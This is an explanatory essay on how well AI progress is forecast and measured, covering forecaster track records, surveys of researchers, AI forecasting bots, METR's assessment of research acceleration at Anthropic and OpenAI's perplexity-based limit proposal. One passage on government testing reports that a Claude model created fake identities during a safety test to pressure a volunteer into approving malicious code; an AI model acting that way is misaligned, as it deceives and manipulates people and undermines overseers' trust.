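The people best known for expecting powerful AI soon have good forecasting records, though some have also overestimated progress. Cotra came third in the 2025 survey. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, came 10th, 16th and 41st, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They did especially well on Cybench, where AI improved faster than most forecasters expected, and on public concern, which grew more slowly than most expected. They did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they expected too much progress. Their colleague decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method, but most of the answers were published numbers that left little room for favouritism.

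Their long scenario, *AI 2027*, was less accurate. It describes how AI might develop from 2025 onwards and includes many numbers that readers can check. By its writers' own count, the measured quantities moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025, or about 75% if every prediction counts equally. Most of its qualitative predictions held up. Progress at 65% of the predicted pace would still be very fast, but this is the clearest case of well-informed forecasters expecting too much from AI itself.

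In January 2026, Cotra also made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, giving five tasks about an 80% chance and five harder tasks about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives Cotra's interim assessment as of 13 August. AI had finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, and several systems had scored full marks at the Mathematical Olympiad. AI could probably also make a simple story game good enough to sell. AI had not clearly managed any of the harder tasks. It had proved more than a dozen new mathematical results, but it was not clear that it could write the paper for a top journal by itself.

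AI had made much less progress on planning events. Cotra was unsure whether an AI could organise a child's birthday party and was confident that none could organise a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. The number of completed tasks alone shows a smaller lead. If the probabilities were right, AI should complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of December, and it had completed three or four with just over 60% of the year gone.

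### How the choice of questions affects the record

Forecasters are most accurate at predicting scores on an existing benchmark about a year ahead, when they know the latest result and the recent trend. They are much less accurate at predicting an ability that no model has yet shown. In 2022, for example, people forecasting the Olympiad had no trend of improving medal results to extrapolate. The same lack of data may explain some of the errors in forecasts of revenue and public concern.

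Benchmarks, like METR's tasks, mostly cover checkable work that companies can train their models to do, so the benchmark results don't show that forecasters underestimate AI in general. Cotra noted that the ten milestones had the same problem, since tasks that are easy to describe precisely are also easier for AI. Nobody has a comparable record for tasks such as managing a difficult project or judging which research idea is worth pursuing. Few of the physical tasks on Grace's first list were due early. One was laundry folding, which respondents had expected by about 2021, but two years later Alexander did not think AI could do it.

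Checking forecasts early can also make them look worse than they are. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 milestones an even chance of happening within 20 years, with the same chance each year until it happens. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about 13 milestones will happen in the first four years, each at least 16 years before its median forecast date. The other 87 won't look late, because their median dates are still 16 years away. A critic who lists only the surprises will therefore conclude that the forecaster was too cautious.

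A fairer test is to compare how many results came early with how many the forecasts allowed for. Respondents to Grace's 2022 survey gave dates by which they thought each of 32 milestones had a 10% chance of being reached. If their forecasts were well calibrated, about three milestones should have been reached before those dates, but eight were. That is too many, even though ChatGPT alone accounts for five of them and respondents were also wrong about things that had already happened. The tournament's forecasts did no better, since its superforecasters gave the Olympiad result only a 2.3% chance.

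More questions from the tournament resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. More of the expert panel's questions for that year are about things other than benchmarks. Its median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of American working hours and self-driving cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips, and a company cannot raise either number by training a model to do well on a test.

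## How well researchers know their colleagues' opinions and predict experiments

People who might act together need a fairly accurate idea of what the others think. Suppose 82 of a field's 100 researchers want a change, but each will say so publicly only if they think at least 60 colleagues agree. If they all guess that 53 agree, nobody speaks up. Their silence looks like evidence that few people want the change, so later guesses are no better. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

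Telling each researcher the true figure in private might not be enough, because none of them would know that the others had heard it too. Common knowledge usually requires a public source. A published survey can create it, and so can an open letter such as "Pacing the Frontier", because its readers know that others are reading it.

### What language researchers thought their colleagues thought

The 60 in this example is invented, but the 82 and the 53 are percentages from a real survey. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran it in May and June 2022 and reported it in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, whether they agreed with 32 statements about their field and what percentage of their colleagues would agree. The published results cover 327 people who had recently co-authored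 at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of all such researchers.

| Statement | Average guess | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| NLP researchers should make more use of insights from other disciplines | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 65% | 88% |
| Better data and more accurate models could solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% |
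| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 49% | 51% |
| Building and releasing an easily misused system is unethical | 57% | 59% |

Some of these gaps probably come from ignorance. Someone with no idea what colleagues think would sensibly guess about 50%, and enough such guesses will make any lopsided opinion look misjudged. But ignorance can't explain all the errors. Half of the respondents thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, so uninformed guesses would have been about right, yet the average guess was at least 12 points too low. Researchers thought their field was keener on scaling, and less interested in linguistics, than it was.

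Michael and colleagues suspect that a few outspoken people skewed respondents' guesses about their colleagues' opinions. About three-quarters of the respondents followed or posted NLP content on Twitter, where enthusiasts for scaling may have been more visible than doubters. Respondents who were more confident in their guesses were not more accurate. Those who were completely confident missed by 21 points on average, a little more than those who were only slightly confident.

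The survey measured how well NLP researchers judged their colleagues' opinions, but not how often misjudging them led researchers to avoid a topic. Michael and colleagues give the example of a young researcher who avoids an important topic because reviewers seem unlikely to value it. They also suggest another reason why NLP researchers did so little interdisciplinary work when 82% wanted more of it. Few may have known how to get useful results that way, and learning their colleagues' real opinions would not have taught them how.

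Respondents guessed their colleagues' opinions well on the statements most closely related to joint restraint. Their average guess was off by two percentage points on the release of easily misused systems. It was also right about government regulation, which 41% supported, although nearly a third of respondents guessed that fewer than 20% did. This suggests that the main obstacle to collective action on these issues in 2022 was probably disagreement rather than misjudgment of colleagues' opinions.

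Michael and colleagues collected these answers months before ChatGPT came out, mostly from academics. Americans made up 58% of the respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main association. Opinions about scaling have probably changed a lot since then. Later progress has supported the view of the 17% more than the majority's, though the newer models depended on new training methods as well as scale. Researchers can know their colleagues' opinions accurately even when those opinions are wrong.

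### Guesses about digital minds

A smaller survey from early 2025 found a similar error among people who work on AI. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 participants how likely it was that computer systems capable of subjective experience would exist by 2040. Participants then guessed the median answer of the other experts in their group, and their pay depended partly on their accuracy.

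| Group | People | Average guess | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital-minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, cognitive science and other academic fields | 20 | 33% | 35% |
| Professional forecasting | 7 | 30% | 15% |

The guesses are much closer together than the real medians. Participants seem to have had a rough idea of what experts in general believed, but little idea of how their own group differed. Only the AI experts' error was statistically significant, and there were too few forecasters to test.

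Caviola and Saad think social pressure may stop people from admitting that they expect digital minds soon. They also think the result may come from who took part. They recruited partly through digital minds research groups and AI safety organisations, so their 18 AI experts probably took the idea more seriously than most of the profession. In a larger and more representative survey they cite, AI researchers put even odds at 2050 instead of 2040. The guess of 32% may therefore have been quite good for AI researchers in general and wrong only for these 18.

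### Which of two ideas will work better

Knowing what colleagues think is more useful when their opinions are well founded. Researchers constantly have to decide which idea to try next, and their predictions can be compared with the results.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. They removed the results and asked which idea had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. Random guessing would be right half the time.

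Wen and colleagues recruited 25 NLP researchers, who had written an average of 19 papers each, and had five of them judge each pair in their speciality. The majority of the five was right on 22 of 45 difficult pairs, or 48.9%. Counting only the best-performing expert on each topic raised this to 60%, but that figure is inflated because the experts were chosen by their results on the same pairs. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 64.4% after the team trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs and connected it to a search tool for papers.

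With only 45 pairs, each figure could be off by about 15 points. The experts may be a little better than chance, and some of the model's lead of seven pairs may be luck. The evidence that a model can learn this skill is much stronger, because the same system was right on 77% of all 1,585 test pairs. Each of those pairs included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. The system also scored 63.6% on a small set of unpublished projects, whose results it could not have read. Models without the special training did no better than guessing.

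Most of the experts' errors look like noise rather than the result of shared prejudices. They did have some prejudices in common, and elaborate mathematics often misled them, for instance. But their opinions overlapped only a little more than chance would produce. On average, each expert agreed with the majority of their own five-person panel 75% of the time, while five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, because each of them is part of it. A majority vote among five people who are each close to guessing is still close to guessing. If each expert had independently been right 60% of the time, the majority would have been right 68% of the time.

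The experts also spent only nine minutes on each pair, much less than they would spend before committing months to a project. Nobody has tested whether a week's thought would have helped.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, repeated the exercise with 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. A model with 8 billion parameters reached 77.1% after training on most of the pairs, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 got 61.1% without such training. This was an easier test of foresight because the researchers left out pairs with nearly equal scores, and because the ideas in their main test came from the same years as those in the training set, so the model did not have to predict the results of a later period. They report, however, that its skill carried over to newer papers from other fields.

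### Judging proposals that nobody has tried

Safety research is harder to score, because a proposal may concern the risks of AI systems that don't exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore tested whether models could predict which of two proposals experienced safety researchers would prefer. Ten researchers rated 135 proposals written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

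Before discussion, when one researcher preferred a proposal, another shared that preference only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion did not increase agreement overall, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that researchers made after the discussion with strong confidence, and these were fewer than a fifth of the total.

Baig and colleagues built their test from these confident judgements, keeping only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, just above the range that chance could explain. None of the other models was clearly better than guessing.

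The 77% shows that safety researchers can recognise some large differences in quality, or at least share a taste. Nobody carried out the proposals, so it is unknown whether the ones they preferred would lead to better research. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also objected that about ten minutes per proposal was too little for a considered opinion. Even so, the low initial agreement is a reason for concern about relying on a single reviewer to choose between safety projects.

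### When researchers can run the experiment

Researchers seldom have to rely on a single prediction, since they can run an experiment and use the result to choose the next one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested skill at choosing experiments this way on eight research problems, such as selecting data for training a language model. The person or model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful AI chip.

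At least two of 24 recruited experts tried each problem, and the model was compared with the best human attempt. The measure is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the ratio is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a ratio of 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost of the average expert's attempt.

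The best models are therefore more efficient than good human researchers at this kind of work, but mediocre at predicting individual results. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same attempts, and asked them to predict each experiment's score. Repeating the previous score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.61 times the typical change from one experiment to the next. Even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.21 on this scale, because training and scoring vary randomly. The best models' error was about halfway between these two figures.

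Researchers who can test ideas quickly and easily don't need to predict results very well. This is probably why the field can make rapid progress even though its experts predicted no better than chance on 45 pairs of ideas. But testing makes up for poor prediction only when the feedback is quick and clear. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or more, although four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. Unlike the best human researchers, the models also rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was luck.

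### From single experiments to a whole field

Researchers may be able to forecast a whole field's progress even if they predict single experiments poorly. Suppose they run 10,000 experiments a year, and each has a one in ten chance of producing a small improvement. Someone with no idea which ones will succeed can predict that about 1,000 will, and will rarely be wrong by more than 60, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out. Forecasters of AI benchmark scores for 2025 came close in several cases without knowing which experiments would produce the gains.

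Luck cancels out only if the experiments succeed or fail independently. If a new chip or training method raises every experiment's chance of success to 15%, there will be about 1,500 improvements, and the forecast will be far too low no matter how many experiments it covers.

Rare breakthroughs are a bigger problem. Suppose the field also makes one breakthrough a year on average, at random times, and each is worth 1,000 ordinary improvements. About 37% of years will have no breakthrough and progress worth about 1,000 improvements, another 37% will have one breakthrough and progress worth about 2,000, and 26% will have two or more and progress worth about 3,000 or more. A forecaster who knew these rates exactly still couldn't predict which kind of year was coming, though the total over a decade would be steadier.

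TasteVal mostly measures ordinary improvements. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model compare 540 of the models' final entries with the published literature, and it found none with a truly new component. The human experts' entries contained none either, and about 72% of them combined existing methods. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent a new component.

Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend across models more than any one model's score, because much of the uncertainty comes from their choice of eight problems, and a different choice would have moved all the scores up or down together. By their measure, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. When they put that rate into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, its median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

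They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that models are improving just as fast at choosing which problems to work on, which TasteVal does not test, and that the improvement will continue even if further progress comes to depend on new ideas. The trend is a reasonable guide to how quickly AI will get better at combining and tuning known methods, but a very poor guide to when AI or anyone else will next invent something like the transformer.

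## Proposals for giving the field better foresight

Researchers could pool what they already know, measure progress more often and keep a public record of their predictions, though none of this would let anyone schedule the next invention like the transformer. Forecasting groups, AI companies, conferences and at least one university have tried some version of these proposals.

### Panels and prediction markets

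A forecasting panel asks the same people questions at regular intervals, so outsiders can see when opinion changes. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel every month. The panel's median expert has underestimated several benchmark scores. The institute hopes to identify the most accurate forecasters and then examine their beliefs about other subjects. In its earlier tournament, however, short-term accuracy was unrelated to people's views of long-term danger.

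Panel members also write down their reasons, which can differ even when they agree on the numbers. In late 2025 the median expert expected people with a year's experience or less to remain about 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies through 2040, half their share in 2019. Some members thought companies would use AI instead of junior staff, while others cited the wider economy. A minister who saw only the 7% figure would not know which of these causes to plan for.

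Organisers can encourage honest forecasts by paying forecasters according to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of their probabilities. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect an error of 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%. But many tournaments pay only the top finishers, and exaggerating gives a forecaster a better chance of an extreme score, good or bad, than reporting honest doubts does.

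Prediction markets pay people for correcting each other. A trader buys a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents suggests a probability of about 60%. Markets work less well for distant events. At 4% interest, a dollar in ten years is worth about 68 cents today, so a trader who is 90% sure of an event in 2036 should not pay 90 cents for the contract unless the market pays interest on the money. Another problem with markets in AI results is that lab employees often know the result early. Their trades would make the price more accurate, but outsiders who keep losing money to them may stop trading.

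Policymakers often want to know what effect an action would have, so forecasters also answer conditional questions. A prediction market can handle these by cancelling every trade if the condition is not met. The answers are easy to misread. Suppose that calm and alarming years are equally likely, and that sharing safety test results halves the chance of a serious accident in both kinds of year.

| | Calm year | Alarming year |
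|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident if labs don't share | 4% | 20% |
| Chance of an accident if labs share | 2% | 10% |
| Chance that labs decide to share | 10% | 90% |

Labs share mostly when they are alarmed, which is also when accidents are more likely. A perfect forecaster would therefore give a 9.2% chance of an accident if labs share and 5.6% if they don't, and a careless reader would conclude that sharing causes accidents. Organisers can avoid this by asking about calm and alarming years separately, or by asking about a decision that will be made by drawing lots.

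### AI forecasters

Experts' time is expensive, and no panel could answer thousands of conditional questions a week. AI systems could, if their answers were good enough.

The forecasting website Metaculus compared AI forecasting programs, or bots, with professional forecasters in a tournament from January to April 2026. People entered 173 bots, which predicted things like Tesla's deliveries for the quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots did not see their answers. Metaculus then combined the best bots' forecasts into one forecast and the professionals' forecasts into another. To score the bots on a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability they gave to what happened by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of the result by 100. If the bots gave 60% and the professionals 66%, the bots score about −9.5.

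The bots averaged −1.25, with a margin of error from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' narrow win may have been luck. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had averaged −20. The probability they gave the actual outcome went from roughly 18% lower than the professionals' to 1% lower. Scored individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The top bot alone scored −4.51. Combining the forecasts of two to ten bots improved the score to around −2, but much larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots.

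ForecastBench, another continuing comparison, also uses only events that have not happened yet, so that no model can have read the answers. According to Epoch AI, the Forecasting Research Institute takes some of the questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases of figures such as share prices. In October 2025, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, and superforecasters did better, with 0.081. Using a straight-line projection, the institute estimated that models would catch up around November 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028. Several earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters relied on questions about past events, whose answers a search tool can easily find.

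The best of Metaculus' own bots used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and companies have released much stronger models since, so bots may well be ahead of the professionals by now. The professionals can also use these models themselves. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues found that an AI assistant improved people's forecasting accuracy by roughly a quarter.

All this evidence comes from questions that were answered within months. Nobody knows whether a bot that predicts car deliveries well is also good at predicting what AI will be like in 2035. Many bots also run on the same few models, so when they agree, they may be repeating one model's mistake.

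### Predictions registered before training

People inside a lab know more about its next model than any panel does. OpenAI registered predictions of GPT-4's coding scores before the model finished training, and labs could make this routine. Before a large training run, a lab would write down the range of scores it expects on each of a set of tests, including tests of dangerous abilities, and afterwards publish the results next to the forecast.

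A lab that doesn't want rivals to see its forecasts can write them in a document and publish only the document's cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the text. When the lab releases the document, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that nobody altered it. But the lab could register twenty forecasts and release only the one that came true, much as companies published only their best private results on Chatbot Arena. To expose this, an outside registrar would have to count the forecasts each lab registers.

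Forecasters also need a measure that includes better algorithms as well as bigger computers. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines one such measure, effective compute, as how many times the earlier model's computing power a team would have needed to match a later model using the earlier algorithms, given about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. If the later model used twice the computing power, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

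*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic already forecasts the results of future models, and that METR saw some of these forecasts while working at the company. The public has not seen them and can't tell how accurate they have been. That record would be useful even if the forecasts were poor, because a lab whose results keep falling outside its forecast ranges does not understand its models well enough to let staff use them without testing them first. Forecasting would still miss any ability that nobody thought to include.

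### Governments as regular observers

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments measure AI themselves. They argued that lawmakers can't keep up with AI if they learn about it mainly from the companies they may need to regulate, or after something has gone wrong. A government with its own staff and equipment could test systems already in use, track scores across the research literature and notice when an ability starts to improve unusually fast. Whittlestone and Clark suggested starting with small pilot projects.

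Britain went further in 2023 when it founded what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests leading companies' models. Its work shows both the value and the hazards of government testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities during one of the institute's tests to pressure a real volunteer into approving malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of harm outside the test.

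When a government relies on AI companies' goodwill for information, the companies decide what it sees. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies in the United States to police themselves on safety, and that most details about the technology have come from those companies. A non-profit, rather than the government, has provided the closest outside look at how fast research moves in a frontier lab.

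### METR inside Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the published results. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training runs and staff numbers. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

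METR's public case relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025.

| Method | Speed compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
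| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (perhaps 1.3 or 3) |

Bot Mutiny reports two explanations for the lower figure with other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. The estimate also depends a good deal on unreleased models. It was about 1.7 before METR could include the newest of them, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace.

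METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of it. If so, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. AI's share is much less certain than the acceleration itself, because METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress within a year, but it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as more data arrived. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

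Readers can check very little of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR wrote about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat.

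That is a serious reason, and secrecy also suits a company about to sell shares. METR could at least reveal that the redactions existed and list their subjects. It also disclosed that criticising them might lead companies to deny it access in future, and that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

Private data showed that Anthropic had told METR something different from what it told the public. The company's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration",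 as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Outsiders could not have found this from public benchmarks, which is the best argument for letting evaluators see internal data. But METR's visit measured only one company at one time, and someone would have to repeat the measurement in the same way to see a trend. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR now has a few employees embedded at Anthropic, which may make this easier.

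### Measuring AI's share of the research

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that every frontier lab regularly publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It includes Anthropic's own figures.

To measure AI's share of the work, Anthropic took about 15,000 research tasks from its July records and internal messages and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how employees did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's part in the task, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The scale, which Epoch AI developed, runs from 0 for no AI to 5 for full autonomy. At level 3, an AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it leads, completing most of the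 task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic admits that there is no standard method and that letting AI judge AI's work is risky.

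The share of work that AI leads is also a poor guide to how much faster research is going. If the 26% stood for working time, and AI had cut that time to zero while everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Doubling the speed would also require the other 74% to take about a third less time. Anthropic's figure and METR's can therefore both be right, but neither can be calculated from the other.

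Companies have also asked their staff how much AI helps. METR (2026) concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic survey was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were not detailed enough. People can badly misjudge their own speed. In a randomised trial by METR in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but people have not necessarily become better at timing themselves. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls for basic details, such as the wording of the question and how long people spent answering, and for named leaders to give their own precise estimates.

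Anthropic reported that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety during one week in July. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power, but Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the company's own figure. That figure may not reflect all of Anthropic's safety effort, since some safety work needs more people than chips.

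### One number for every lab

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs compare their models by perplexity and use that measure to agree on limits. The proposal, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, came with figures that OpenAI had previously kept private.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Testers run it on text it was not trained on and record the probability *p* it gave to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. At a log-perplexity of 0.99, the perplexity is 2.7, so the model is as uncertain as if 2.7 tokens were equally likely. Its typical probability for the right token (the geometric mean) is 1/2.7, or 37%. The table applies this calculation to Pachocki's figures, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do.

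| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | More than 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | New abilities that nobody can yet name |

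Pachocki argues that a model gains most of its abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict a huge amount of text, and that later training mainly brings them out. Models master benchmarks within a few years, but OpenAI has kept tracking perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity would also still work if AI took over the research, since it does not depend on who designed the model.

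Pachocki worries that the jump in mathematics could be repeated in AI research. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, but the important results began only with the model at 0.76. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a similar flood of improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that research on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

Under the proposal, labs would agree in advance how to test models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and would challenge each other's safety arguments by the time anyone first used such a model. They would also commit to stop at a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a specific safety goal. Pachocki's example of such a goal is a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. The labs would then set the next limit. PYMNTS observed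 that the proposal gives neither a first limit nor a date.

Pachocki admits that labs can't easily compare their scores, since they train and test on different text. OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, so they are a poor guide to its oldest models, which learned from little code. Labs also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, with a total loss of 200, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their log-perplexities, or losses per token, are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the loss by the number of bytes instead removes this difference, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested reporting scores that way.

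Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task people care about, as Pachocki concedes. Eliezer Yudkowsky likewise said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. The proposal therefore calls for labs to prepare for unknown abilities, but testers would still have to guess what to test for.

The measure's most serious weakness may be that it misses progress outside pretraining. GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, yet it was far more capable because OpenAI had taught its models to reason at length. If the labs had agreed in 2023 to stop just below GPT-4's score, they could have made most of that progress without breaking the agreement. A limit on perplexity alone would encourage them to seek progress outside pretraining again, so the "other measurements" in Pachocki's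 proposal would need to capture much of that progress.

Nobody knows the lowest possible score either. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.6, but only 15% if it is 0.3. Pachocki expects small improvements near the minimum to bring large gains in intelligence, so if labs space their limits evenly, each step could be more dangerous than the one before.

Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that low perplexity does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS. This is true, since a model can lower its perplexity by predicting people's mistakes as well as their knowledge, but Pachocki proposed it as a measure of general ability, not truthfulness. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's graph came partly from how the company measured perplexity. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that the test used little text and that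 OpenAI changed how it divided text into tokens after GPT-4. He also questioned whether lower perplexity caused the jump in mathematics, because many other things were improving at the same time.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, welcomed the figures and called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits. Microsoft soon reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6. The two scores are comparable because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test text and both companies split text into tokens the same way. Two labs can therefore compare scores if they cooperate closely, but Suleyman called the arrangement a special case.

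OpenAI's graph also shows a steep improvement in 2026, which the company attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in small part to automation. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. The companies may differ, or one of the estimates may be wrong. Anthropic could help outsiders judge by publishing its own scores, though Mowshowitz notes that rules on new share offerings may prevent this until at least 14 December.

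### Asking authors what could go wrong

The schemes above measure how capable AI is becoming. Conferences and funders have also asked researchers to predict what people will do with their work.

NeurIPS required every paper submitted in 2020 to include a statement of its possible benefits and harms to society. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) studied a sample of these statements and found that authors varied widely in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they admitted. Many discussed bias, privacy, jobs or the environment. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded that authors had needed clearer guidance and better incentives. Authors have an incentive to be vague, because describing a serious harm gives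 reviewers a reason to worry about the paper.

In 2021 NeurIPS made the impact statement optional and added a checklist on which authors report whether they have discussed possible harms. It also issued ethical guidelines for authors and let specialist reviewers examine papers that raised concerns. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) covers 231 of that year's statements and all the public ethics reviews. Authors disagreed about whether they or somebody else should prevent the harms they described. ICML, another leading conference, later required an impact statement, but authors can meet the requirement without predicting anything by pasting in a standard sentence, provided by the conference, which says that they see no consequences they need to highlight.

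None of these studies could measure whether the authors' predictions came true, because the statements seldom contain anything specific enough to score. Including a probability and a date would help, such as a 20% chance that criminals will be using the method within three years. Timing is a harder problem, because authors write the statement after they have finished the research and often after they have posted the preprint.

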